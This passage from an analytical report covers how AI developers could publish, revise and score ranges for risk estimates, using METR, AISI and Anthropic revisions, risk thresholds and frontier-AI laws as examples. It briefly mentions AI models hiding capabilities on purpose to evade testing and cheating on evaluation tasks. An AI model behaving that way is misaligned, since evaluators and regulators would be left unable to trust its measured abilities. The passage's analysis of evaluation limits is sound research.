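Under one proposal, a team would write detailed accounts of AI disasters, including how each would unfold and what could stop it. Insurance underwriters, who set prices for risks, would then estimate how often each disaster might happen and what it would cost. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would repeat. Each round would identify some disasters that no one had imagined before.

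The US government already asks insurers to do something like the second step for terrorism. Its 2024 data request described a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and specified the wind speed. Insurers had to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. Nobody had ever set off such a bomb, but the insurers could look up which buildings they covered in the area.

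The calculation treats losses as a compound Poisson process, in which events occur at random at some average rate and each causes a loss of random size. The expected yearly loss is the rate multiplied by the average loss per event. In a hypothetical portfolio, ordinary AI-assisted frauds that happen twice a year and cost $10 million each add $20 million a year. If the writing team then thinks of an attack on payment systems that underwriters expect once in 200 years at a cost of $5 billion, the attack adds another $25 million a year. The estimate more than doubles, although the underlying risk has not changed.

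*Dark Speculation* recommends keeping the writers and the underwriters independent. This seems wise, because vivid detail tends to make a story seem more likely, when each added detail can only make it less likely. The paper also argues that the process would restrain excessive pessimism, since a frightening story has to hold up when an underwriter asks how it would happen. Its evidence is a mathematical model in which the process gives better estimates than history alone, under reasonable assumptions about the costs of the process. The model doesn't show that real underwriters could put good numbers on AI disasters, for which they lack the kind of knowledge that terrorism insurers have about the damage a bomb does to a building.

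### Are these probabilities worth having?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways. The forecaster can count similar events, as car insurers do, or use a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they work out the chance of an asteroid impact. Without either, the forecaster has only personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all estimates of human extinction from AI rest on personal judgement alone.

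Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good record on ordinary questions shows skill with rare ones. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and what happened. If a disaster does not occur, someone who gave it a 1% chance loses 0.0001 points, and someone who gave it 0.01% loses practically nothing. A forecaster could overstate every rare risk a hundredfold and still rank near the top. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an earlier FRI tournament in which fairly typical answers about extinction from AI differed by a factor of at least 100.

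Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, raise a different problem in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). They accept that tests can establish a lower limit on a model's capabilities and, with enough effort, assess some risks of misuse. But they argue that tests cannot establish an upper limit or reliably assess the risks from AI that acts on its own. Any risk model that uses test results would have the same problem.

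Its effect on a range can be large. In the three-factor example, if there is a 10% chance that weak testing has missed abilities that would make losses twenty times higher, and the factors are independent, the lower end of the 90% range stays near $9 million, but the upper end triples from $465 million to about $1.4 billion. Murray and colleagues leave this possibility out of their published ranges. They expect that if their risk models included the chance that testers had missed abilities, or that an AI model had hidden them on purpose, it would outweigh every other factor.

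Defenders of such estimates reply that nobody can avoid making them. Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $10 million and would prevent an attack that costs society $10 billion. If the developer says it weighs society's losses like its own and still decides against the safeguard, it is acting as though the chance of that attack is below 1 in 1,000. Outsiders can ask whether the developer would defend that number, even if it never wrote it down. Governments also act on contested judgements about one-off events. In 2011, the US president had to decide whether to raid Osama bin Laden's compound when officials' estimates of the chance that he was there ranged from about 40% to 95%.

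The reply shows that decisions imply probabilities, but it doesn't show that the published ones are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves advise governments to prefer policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates, and a disclosed range helps governments identify those policies. If the range for the $10 billion attack is 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the safeguard is worth up to $100,000 at one end and $100 million at the other, so the case for a $10 million safeguard depends on where in the range the true chance lies. A $50,000 safeguard would be worth buying at any point in the range. This reasoning fails if the true chance could lie well above the range, which is the MIRI authors' concern.

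The two objections apply to some estimates much more than to others.

| Estimate | "No validated method" (Narayanan and Kapoor) | "No upper limit" (Barnett and Thiergart) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on a test | Hardly applies, since another team can repeat the test | Applies if readers treat the upper end as the most the model can do |
| Uplift in a trial | Applies weakly, since another team can repeat the trial | Applies if participants failed to get the most out of the model |
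| Losses from ordinary cybercrime | Applies to the effect of AI, less to losses without it, for which there are records | Applies to the upper end |
| Chance of a human-caused epidemic | Applies strongly, because there are few comparable events | Applies to the upper end, especially for future models |
| Chance of losing control of AI | Applies fully | Applies fully |

A developer could therefore publish an ordinary range for the first three rows, as long as it says what the upper end leaves out. For an epidemic, it could publish the spread of expert answers and label it as judgement. For loss of control, it may not be able to defend any upper end, but it could still report the lowest and highest estimates from its own staff and outside experts, and state that the true chance may lie outside that range.

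## Showing the first estimate and later revisions

On 20 February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its public tracker with a time horizon of about 14.5 hours. Eleven days later, METR lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes because it had found a mistake in how it fitted its curve. The model and the test results were the same. A reader who sees only the two figures can't tell whether the model got worse, the tests got harder or METR corrected an error.

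A revision record is a table in which a developer keeps each earlier estimate beside its later values and gives the reason for every change.

### What goes in each row

Each row in the revision table needs a date, the range and its stated probability, the best guess, the model version and safeguards it covers, and the cause of the change. The developer adds rows but never edits or deletes one. It should also add a row when it reviews an estimate and leaves it unchanged, since readers otherwise can't tell whether an unchanged estimate has been reviewed.

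Four causes cover nearly every revision, and each calls for different treatment of the old range.

| Cause | What has changed | What the developer does with the old range |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | What the developer knows | Leaves it as it was and scores it later |
| Changed method | How the developer turns evidence into an estimate | Recalculates it with the new method and prints both versions |
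| Corrected error | Only that somebody has found a mistake | Marks it as wrong and corrects every other estimate with the same mistake |
| Changed model or safeguard | The thing that the estimate describes | Closes the old series and starts a new one |

An estimate often changes for several reasons at once. In the invented ransomware case, the developer's best guess was $40 million in added losses, and a year later it is $60 million. The developer has learned from police records that far more criminals use the model than it had assumed, which multiplies the estimate by 2.25. It has also strengthened its filters, which cuts losses by a third.

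If the developer applies the new evidence first, the estimate rises from $40 million to $90 million, and the filters then remove $30 million. If it applies the filters first, they seem to remove only about $13 million, lowering the estimate to about $27 million. The ratios are the same in either order, so for any estimate made by multiplying factors, the developer should publish "2.25 times higher because of new evidence, one third lower because of stronger filters" and give dollar amounts only for the totals.

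### Revisions and mistakes in company accounts

Accountants have strict rules for distinguishing a revised estimate from an error because investors react very differently to the two. Under the international standard IAS 8, a company changes an estimate when it gets new information or circumstances change. It uses the new figure from then on and leaves its past accounts as they were. A company makes an error when it fails to use, or misuses, reliable information that was available when it prepared the accounts and that it could reasonably have obtained. If the error is material, the company must restate the earlier figures. US rules make much the same distinction.

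MQB, the fictional software publisher from the SEC's 2002 proposal, estimated returns of $145 million. If shops send back $150 million because a rival launches a better product, MQB has a change in estimate. If the estimate was $5 million too low because somebody left one warehouse out of the spreadsheet, MQB has an error. The dollar difference is the same, but the error gives investors reason to wonder whether the spreadsheet has other omissions.

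The test is harder to apply to AI because developers have no settled standard for what they could reasonably have found out. Suppose a tester discovers in June that a simple change to the instructions doubles a model's score. The developer's January estimate looks like an error if other laboratories were already using that change in January, but the higher score is new evidence if the tester invented it. Developers will usually prefer to call it new evidence, so the record should show when the information first became available and to whom, so that readers can judge for themselves.

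IAS 8 also has a default that AI developers should not copy. When a company can't easily tell a change of method from a change in an estimate, it treats the change as a change in an estimate, so it does not recalculate past figures. For AI, that would remove the comparison readers most need. If a developer switches to a new test and its risk estimate halves, readers will want to know what estimate the new test would have given for last year's model.

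### How insurers and statisticians keep old figures in view

An insurer can wait years to learn what a year's accidents will cost, because injured people take time to recover and lawsuits take time to settle. Meanwhile, it has to estimate the total, and it revises that estimate every year. In the United States, insurers report these revisions to regulators in tables that go back ten years. The table below is a small invented example, in millions of dollars.

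| Year of the accidents | Estimate after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 100 | 108 | 115 | 117 |
| 2023 | 110 | 119 | 126 | |
| 2024 | 120 | 130 | | |
| 2025 | 125 | | | |

Each row follows one year's accidents as the insurer learns more. No single revision looks alarming, but the insurer tends to raise its first estimate by about 8% in the following year and by another 6% the year after. If the pattern continues, the latest estimate of $125 million will end up near $146 million. An analyst can work this out without seeing any claim files, and can ask the insurer why its estimate doesn't already account for the pattern.

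An AI developer could build the same table, with one row per model and columns for the estimate at release, after six months and after a year. If its capability estimates nearly always rise after release, its elicitation before release is too weak, and the developer should raise the upper end of its next range to match.

Statistical agencies have a different problem. Governments and banks need figures before the data are complete. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis normally publishes three estimates of each quarter's economic growth over about three months, and revises them again in later years. It first estimated that the economy shrank at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. It revised that to 6.2% a month later, then to 6.3%, and by 2011 to 8.9%. In early 2009, officials were designing a response to the financial crisis using figures that made the economy look much healthier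 than it was.

The agency calls its first figure the "advance" estimate, publishes revisions on a schedule announced beforehand and reports how large its past revisions have been. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia keeps the superseded figures, so researchers can see which figures were available on a particular date. A developer that announced when it would revisit its estimates could also revise them more easily, because scheduled changes attract less suspicion than sudden ones.

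### METR's revisions

METR's estimates for two Claude models make a good trial of the record, because METR has published most of what it needs.

| Model and date | Best guess | 95% interval | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 19 December 2025 | 289 minutes (4 h 49 min) | 110 to 1,268 minutes | First estimate |
| Opus 4.5, 29 January 2026 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | Changed method: new tasks and new testing software |
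| Opus 4.5, 3 March 2026 | 256 to 320 minutes, inferred from a cut of "up to 20%" | No figure in the update log | Corrected error |
| Opus 4.6, 20 February 2026 | About 14.5 hours | 6 to 98 hours | First estimate |
| Opus 4.6, 3 March 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 hours | Corrected error |

In the January revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, some because their instructions were confusing or a model could easily cheat on them. It also moved from its own testing software to a system built by AISI. METR then tested the changes separately, as the ransomware developer should. With the old tasks and the new software, Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was 270 minutes, so the new software lowered the estimate by about 7% and the new tasks raised it by about 19%. These percentages are rough because results vary by chance between sets of runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same software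 change raised the estimate from 122 minutes to 164.

The March correction addressed an error in METR's software. METR (2026) explained that the software had fitted each curve with a penalty for steepness that was missing from METR's description of the method. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model passes most of METR's tasks, so its fitted curve crosses 50% near or beyond the longest ones, and a shallower curve crosses later. The error therefore inflated the horizons of the best models and tended to reduce those of weak ones. METR fixed it by making the penalty negligible.

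The size of a revision is a poor guide to its cause. For Opus 4.6, the fix lowered the best guess by 17% and the upper end of the interval by about a third. Other choices would have changed the estimate more. Using only the tasks that METR keeps private gives 7 hours 11 minutes, and one attempt to adjust for errors in the human times gives 7 hours 38 minutes. Neither gap is an error, because METR never claimed to use those methods, and it is very unsure about the second.

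METR's public tracker has a dated log and keeps the results from the old task suite in a separate view. The entry for 3 March reads "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements" and gives no figures. The change has already confused readers. In a copy of Wikipedia's *METR*, a sentence gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes, while the table below it has 11 hours 59 minutes. The same table has Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, which is METR's January value, so it appears to compare one model's value from before the fix with another's from after it. AIgazine, a news site, reported 14.5 hours with an interval of 6 to nearly 98 hours, and an article like that may stay online for years. A row with the old value, the new value and the cause would show anyone who finds the old number what replaced it and why.

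It is important to keep the old data as well as the old estimates. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, used both of METR's public datasets to test whether an AI agent becomes more likely to fail as it gets further into a task. In the older data, and under several assumptions that the data can't confirm, Zhao found this pattern in all five leading models. In the newer data, Zhao found it in three of the five models that allowed the same test, and in none of ten when using only tasks with timed human attempts. If METR had overwritten the older dataset, nobody could have seen how much the conclusion depends on which version is used.

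Outsiders' estimates belong in the record too. When Fithian refitted METR's results with a more flexible curve, the new estimates for some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. A row labelled "changed method, outside estimate" would make clear that METR had not made a mistake, since its intervals never included uncertainty about which curve to use.

### When the trend changes

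A revision can also apply to a rate of progress. AISI first estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 8 months, and later revised this to 4.7 months. The revision raised the implied growth in task length from about 2.8 times per year to about 5.9 times. Later models exceeded both trends.

AISI may have revised its estimate because it underestimated the earlier pace, or because the pace picked up after its first estimate. It could help readers tell which by publishing the doubling time for the original models, recalculated with its current tests, beside the doubling time for all models so far. It should also record the later models as misses, even if it waits for more data before changing the trend.

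METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 in January, mainly because METR changed its tasks. Newer models had little effect, since METR compared mostly the same models under both task suites. The new tasks lowered its estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones, which made the trend line steeper. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR's revision and AISI's would look alike in a headline because both show faster progress than before, but METR's new tasks weren't evidence of what AI companies had done since the previous estimate.

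### Anthropic's change of rating

Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August, and attributed the change to the incidents in cybersecurity tests. That looks like a response to new evidence, but the August rating also covers more capable models, including Mythos 5, so the revision may partly reflect a change in the models.

Anthropic could separate the effect of new evidence from the effect of new models by rating the February models again using what it knew in August. The gap between that rating and the original one would come from new evidence, and the rest of the change would come from the new models. If the new models account for most of the rise, Anthropic could reduce the risk by restricting them. If the incidents exposed a weakness in its earlier reasoning, the risk from models already in use had been higher all along than Anthropic thought.

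Anthropic also revised its chemical and biological estimate after finding a gap in its classifiers, the filters that check for dangerous requests and answers. If the gap was there from the start, the safeguard had not changed, and the earlier estimate had assumed protection that did not exist. That estimate should be labeled an error only if reasonable testing would have found the gap sooner. Closing the gap does change the safeguard, so the record should have one row for the estimate with the gap and another for the estimate after the repair. A single row with the repaired figure would hide the period in which the risk was higher than Anthropic had said.

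### Scoring old ranges

Once a record has enough entries, outsiders can check whether the ranges were reliable. The simplest measure is coverage, the share of ranges that turned out to contain the value being estimated.

Suppose that a developer states 20 ranges at 90%, so that about 18 should hold, but only 13 do. If the ranges were honest and independent, the number that hold would follow a binomial distribution, and the chance of 13 or fewer is:

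Σ (k = 0 to 13) C(20, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0024

That is about 0.2%, so the ranges were almost certainly too narrow. If 16 of the 20 had held, the chance would be 13%, which is only weak evidence that they were too narrow. Three of five holding would be about as weak, at 8%.

The assumption that the ranges are independent is doubtful, because many of a developer's ranges may rest on one estimate of how many criminals use AI. If that estimate is wrong, those ranges will fail together. In an extreme case, the 20 ranges might form four groups of five, with all the ranges in a group either holding or failing together. At least ten ranges would then fail about 5% of the time, compared with about once in 140,000 tries if the ranges were independent. The developer should say which of its ranges share assumptions before anyone calculates coverage.

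Coverage is also easy to manipulate. A developer could reach 90% exactly by publishing nine ranges so wide that they can't fail and one that is certain to. The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For a range from l to u that should hold with probability 1 − α, and a true value x, the score is:

- (u − l), if x falls inside the range
- (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − x), if x falls below it
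- (u − l) + (2/α) × (x − u), if x falls above it

Lower scores are better. The factor 2/α sets how heavily misses are penalized relative to width. Raising the upper end of the range by one unit always adds one unit to the score for width, and it lowers the penalty by 2/α units whenever the true value lies above the range. These effects cancel out on average when the chance of a value above the range is α/2, which is 5% for a 90% range. A developer therefore gets its best expected score by publishing the range it believes in.

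The invented biological trial in the comparison with accounting had an 80% range of 4 to 20 points of uplift, so α is 0.2 and each point outside the range adds a penalty of 10. Suppose a much larger trial later finds an uplift of 22 points.

| Published range | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 points | 8 | 60 | 68 |
| 4 to 20 points | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| 0 to 40 points | 40 | 0 | 40 |

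The middle range scores best even though the result fell outside it, because it missed narrowly and the widest range gave readers very little information. One result isn't enough to show which developer is better at estimating, so the scores need to be averaged over many estimates.

A developer has to fix the unit of measurement in advance, because choosing it after seeing the results could let the developer decide which estimate wins. METR's first 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Suppose a rival had published a 95% interval of 200 to 300 minutes, and the true value was 320. Measured in minutes, the rival would win with the lower score, 900 to METR's 1,158. Measured in doublings, which suit a quantity that grows exponentially, METR would win with 3.5 to the rival's 4.3.

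Estimates based on test results can be checked more quickly. An analyst can hide some tasks, fit the statistical model to the rest and see how well it predicts results on the hidden ones. Fithian did this with METR's data, scoring the predicted chance of success on each hidden task, and the more flexible curves did better than the baseline on all 12 measures. METR ran a similar check and found that its predictions improved when it gave every AI model's curve the same slope. Neither check scored a published range, but a developer that lists "changed method" as the cause of a revision could use this kind of check to show that the new method predicts better, rather than just producing a more convenient number.

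### What a score can't settle

The 320 minutes used as the true value in the METR example is itself a later estimate. METR published old and new estimates side by side for seven models, and six of the new estimates fell inside the old 95% intervals. The exception was the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new estimate of 3.6 minutes was just below the old interval's lower bound of 4.0 minutes.

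Six out of seven is hard to interpret because two effects bias it in opposite directions. The later estimate has its own random error, so if two estimates are independent and equally precise, the second will fall inside the first one's 95% interval only about 83% of the time, even when both methods are sound. But METR's estimates were far from independent. Zhao counted 155 tasks and 1,707 runs that appear in both datasets, so 68% of the tasks in the new suite came from the old one. This overlap makes agreement more likely, and any mistake in the shared tasks would affect both estimates without showing up as a disagreement. An estimate from an independent team using its own tasks would be a much better test.

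Outsiders have almost no outcomes to score estimates of catastrophe against, so they have to score estimates of quantities earlier in the causal chain, such as uplift in repeated trials, the number of times attackers get past the filters, or losses from ordinary cybercrime. Accurate ranges for these quantities are a reason to take the developer's methods seriously, though the developer could still be badly wrong about how these quantities affect the risk of a disaster.

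The record allows one test of a developer's estimates that doesn't require a disaster to happen. If an estimate already reflects everything the developer knows, new evidence should on average not change it, since a developer that expects to raise a figure next year ought to raise it now. For a rare disaster, the usual pattern would be many small reductions as years pass without incident and an occasional large increase after a warning sign. Several increases in a row would suggest that the developer is reacting too slowly. If increases and reductions were equally likely, six increases in a row would happen in about one of every 64 records. The test works only on revisions caused by new evidence about the same model with the same safeguards, so it can't be applied to a record that doesn't separate the four causes of revision.

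## How thresholds and laws bear on the range

Even if a range is careful and has a full revision record, a developer can't use it to decide whether to release a model until somebody decides which part of the range counts.

In another invented case, a developer has promised to hold back a model if more than 10% of skilled attackers could get past its filters within a week. Its best guess is 6%, with a 90% range of 2% to 15%. The model passes if the developer compares its best guess with the limit, but fails if it uses the upper end of the range. Either reading fits the promise, which concerns the true share of attackers, a number nobody knows.

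### Four rules for one range

| Rule | Comparison | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 2% against the 10% limit | Release |
| Centre | 6% against the 10% limit | Release |
| Upper end | 15% against the 10% limit | Hold back |
| Chance of being over the limit | About 18% against a tolerated chance of, say, 5% | Hold back |

Anyone who wants definitive evidence of danger before acting is applying the lower-end rule, even though that rule sounds reckless. The centre rule makes sense when a wrong release and an unnecessary delay would be about equally bad. But if the best guess is a median, a model that only just passes has nearly a 50% chance of being over the limit.

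The fourth rule depends on an assumption about the shape of the range. The 18% comes from treating 6% as the median and the values above it as log-normal, with a 5% chance of exceeding 15%. The rule's advantage is that it shows the trade-off. With an 18% chance of being over the limit, holding the model back is worthwhile if a wrong release would do more than about 5.6 times as much harm as a delay.

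The developer could get around the upper-end rule by publishing a narrower range. The same beliefs give an 80% range with an upper end of about 12% and a 50% range with an upper end just under 9%. If the developer published the 50% range, the model would pass a 10% limit, even though nobody had learned anything new about it. The promise therefore has to state the probability as well as the limit, as in "we will hold the model back if the upper end of our 90% range is above 10%".

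In a forecast of timing, the early end of the range is the dangerous one. A developer that expects to reach a threshold between March and November should have its safeguards ready by March.

### Safety margins

Engineers design a lift cable to hold several times its normal load, in case the load, the steel or the maintenance is worse than they expect. An AI developer can add a similar margin by raising its estimate or lowering its limit. In the filter case, the model passes if the best guess is multiplied by 1.5, which gives 9%, but fails if it is doubled to 12%. Since the multiplier can decide the outcome, the developer should choose it before seeing the estimate.

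A margin should cover errors that the range leaves out. If the range of 2% to 15% covers only chance differences between the attackers who took part in the test, the developer needs a margin for real attackers who are more skilled. If it has already widened the range for that reason, adding a margin as well counts the same uncertainty twice.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that developers can adapt, bases the size of the margin on how uncertain the assessment is, without giving a formula. One example threshold is a model that succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The template calls for stronger protection against theft of the weights before a developer builds such a model, so the developer also needs a margin for time.

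Suppose the protection takes six months to set up. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, it will grow about 2.4-fold in that time. The developer would have to start work when its best model could complete tasks of about 3.3 hours. If its estimates could be too low by a factor of two, it should start when the estimate is about 1.7 hours.

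### OpenAI's "cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of its two capability levels, in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at the Critical cyber level, and it began a limited release two days later. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

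OpenAI's August decision followed an upper-end rule. The company acted because the threshold lay within the range of what Astra might be able to do, even though this meant stopping some of its own work. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards before establishing that the model needed them. Developers will therefore sometimes act on the upper end even when no range has been published and no law requires them to act.

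Like METR's "plausibly", "cannot rule out" could describe very different probabilities. The label also doesn't show whether OpenAI learned something in the following 25 days that moved its best guess over the threshold, or decided that being unable to rule it out was enough. A range for each date would have shown which. In this case, the "Critical" label changed who could use which capabilities, although the word sounds like a reason to stop.

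An upper-end rule also gets easier to trigger as models become too capable for existing tests to measure. Unless testers build harder tests, they won't be able to rule out the highest level for any later model, and the label will no longer distinguish one model from another. This at least gives developers a commercial reason to pay for harder tests.

### Should there be a limit on risk at all?

Both Astra's level and METR's eight-hour example are capability thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) instead examines limits on the probability and severity of harm, like those regulators set for aircraft and nuclear plants. For example, a developer might promise that its model will not raise the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than a stated number of percentage points.

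Their best argument for such limits is that they apply directly to harm, which is what people care about. A capability threshold can cover an ability that turns out to be harmless, and thresholds for hacking and biology can allow very different amounts of harm. Limits in expected deaths or dollars would let a developer compare the two. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for the developer to decide that the risk is acceptable whatever the estimate turns out to be, and it leaves the developer free to find the cheapest safeguards that work.

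The main argument against risk thresholds is that risk estimates are unreliable, partly because companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might attack and how. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. Estimating risk involves so much judgement that a company can reach the answer it wants and still appear rigorous.

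Choosing the limit is hard too. In other industries, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. That 100,000-fold spread is far wider than the roughly 200-fold range for losses in SaferAI's ransomware model. Regulators who agree on the range for a risk could therefore still disagree about whether it is acceptable.

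The limit and the range also have to cover the same risks. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which is about the same total. A launch company that compared only its debris risk with the new limit could triple that risk and still appear to comply. AI developers could make the same mistake by comparing the range for one kind of attack with a limit meant for all of them.

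A related mistake is to count only the risk that a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. If several companies release similar models, each can say that its own adds almost no risk.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set a limit on risk, use a risk model to find the capability level at which they would exceed it, and base decisions mainly on that level. The risk limit should inform decisions but not determine them. For instance, exceeding it could require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

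Their approach suits ranges well because it allows for an answer between yes and no. British nuclear regulation already has a middle zone. A yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, operators in industries regulated this way must keep reducing the risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI developer could release a model when its whole range is under the limit, stop when the whole range is over it, and have extra duties when the limit falls inside the range, as it does in the filter case. However, a company under pressure can override a limit that only informs its decision, which is a good reason to spell out the extra duties in advance.

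### How rules tempt developers to shade the range

A developer with billions of dollars riding on a release will notice which number matters.

| What matters to the developer | Tempting change to "6%, range 2% to 15%" | How it might show up later |
|---|---|---|
| The upper end must be under 10% | Narrow the range to 4% to 9% | Far fewer than 90% of its ranges hold |
| The best guess must be well under 10% | Lower the best guess to 3% and keep the ends | True values land above its best guesses much more than half the time |
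| Somebody may sue if the range proves wrong | Widen the range to 0.1% to 60% | Nearly all of its 90% ranges hold |

Outsiders could catch all three by scoring past ranges, but only for quantities that somebody eventually measures.

A strict limit and a threat of lawsuits would together keep developers honest only if the two were about equally strong, because the first and third temptations pull in opposite directions. When a delayed release costs far more than any likely penalty, the developer will narrow the range.

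Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' estimates, or that companies use more assessors from more varied backgrounds, including outsiders. Companies could also ask different people to estimate different steps. For a biological attack, one person might estimate how much the model helps with obtaining a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it, so that nobody can adjust a single answer to bring the overall estimate under the limit. This protects against one biased assessor but much less against optimism that the assessors share. If five assessors each underestimate a different step's probability by 20%, the product falls to 0.8⁵, or about a third, of its correct value.

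### What the laws require

None of the three main laws and codes for frontier AI requires a developer to publish a range for risk.

| | Range for risk | Maximum penalty for a misleading statement |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, backed by the AI Act | Allowed | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Not mentioned | $1 million per violation |
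| New York, RAISE Act | Not mentioned | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under the EU code, developers can express a risk estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in words or numbers. They must give more detail about timing. A developer that has set risk tiers must estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has already reached. Under the European Commission chapter, this forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

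The code also comes closest to specifying which part of a range counts. Developers must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for capability gains after the assessment, weak elicitation and safeguards that fail. It should also reflect how accurate similar past assessments were, which gives a revision record an official use. The chapter's recitals, which guide its interpretation, endorse the precautionary principle for risks where the data do not yet permit a complete assessment. These provisions favour the upper end of the range, but the code does not specify how large the margin should be.

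CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose their own acceptable level of risk under the code but must do so in advance. If they change it later, they must record how and why in a dated, versioned changelog. A developer that switched from an upper-end rule to a centre rule would therefore leave a record that the regulator could see.

The code is voluntary, but the AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its maximum fine this year would be 3% of that, or about $138 million.

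California's law more directly governs what developers publish. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months, but the public has no right to see that summary.

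The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It gives no probability for "material". A developer whose estimated probability of such an incident ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 could cite the lower end to argue that it has nothing to report.

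SB 53 bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk. If a developer's own assessment gave a range of 2% to 15% and its published summary mentioned only 6%, California's attorney general could argue that the summary was misleading. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments to the bill added that exemption and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. The ban covers smaller developers too, but only larger ones face the penalty, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

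The final maximum fine of $1 million is small for these companies. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, or about $1 million every 16 minutes. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry the company more than the fine.

The more useful part of SB 53 may be that a large developer can also face a penalty for breaking its own published safety framework. If the framework contains a rule such as "we will hold back a model when the upper end of our 90% range is above 10%", that rule becomes enforceable. This also gives developers a reason to keep their rules vague. A developer can change its framework, but it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days.

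New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, concentrates on disclosure and follows the same model of published frameworks and reports. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. That ban would have forced courts to decide how much risk was too much, and probably which end of a range to use.

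### Would a safe harbour help?

Developers' lawyers have a reason to prefer "low" to "0.1% to 2%", because it is much harder to prove that a word was false. Company forecasts raised a similar problem in US securities law, and in 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for them. It protects a company from private lawsuits by investors over a forward-looking statement, such as a profit forecast, if the company labels the statement as forward-looking and names the important factors that could make it wrong. Even without those warnings, an investor must prove that whoever made the statement knew it was false.

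The safe harbour would rarely protect an AI risk estimate. It covers only companies that already report to the SEC, and it excludes initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. The definition of a forward-looking statement mostly concerns finances and business plans, so an estimate of the chance of an epidemic fits it awkwardly. Alphabet or Meta might be able to use the safe harbour against shareholders who claimed that a risk estimate had misled them, but it would not protect them from a hospital that sued after a ransomware attack. The State of AI, a website about the industry, makes the broader point that these rules rest on the assumption that the worst outcome is financial.

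The good-faith exemption in California's SB 53 is the closest AI equivalent to the securities safe harbour. It is stricter in one way, because a statement about catastrophic risk must be reasonable as well as honest to qualify, whereas the safe harbour can protect an honest but unreasonable forecast. A developer that can show how it produced its range, and that it used all the evidence it had, is therefore in a better position than one that published a guess.

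A safe harbour written for AI could go further and protect a range that later proves wrong, as long as the developer had published the assumptions behind it and updated it when the evidence changed. It should not protect a developer that knew the range was wrong, or limit compensation for people the model harms. The EU chapter does something similar for incidents by stating in its recitals that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Regulators could easily add a similar statement about revising an estimate.

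### Ninety-three pages of risk and no estimate

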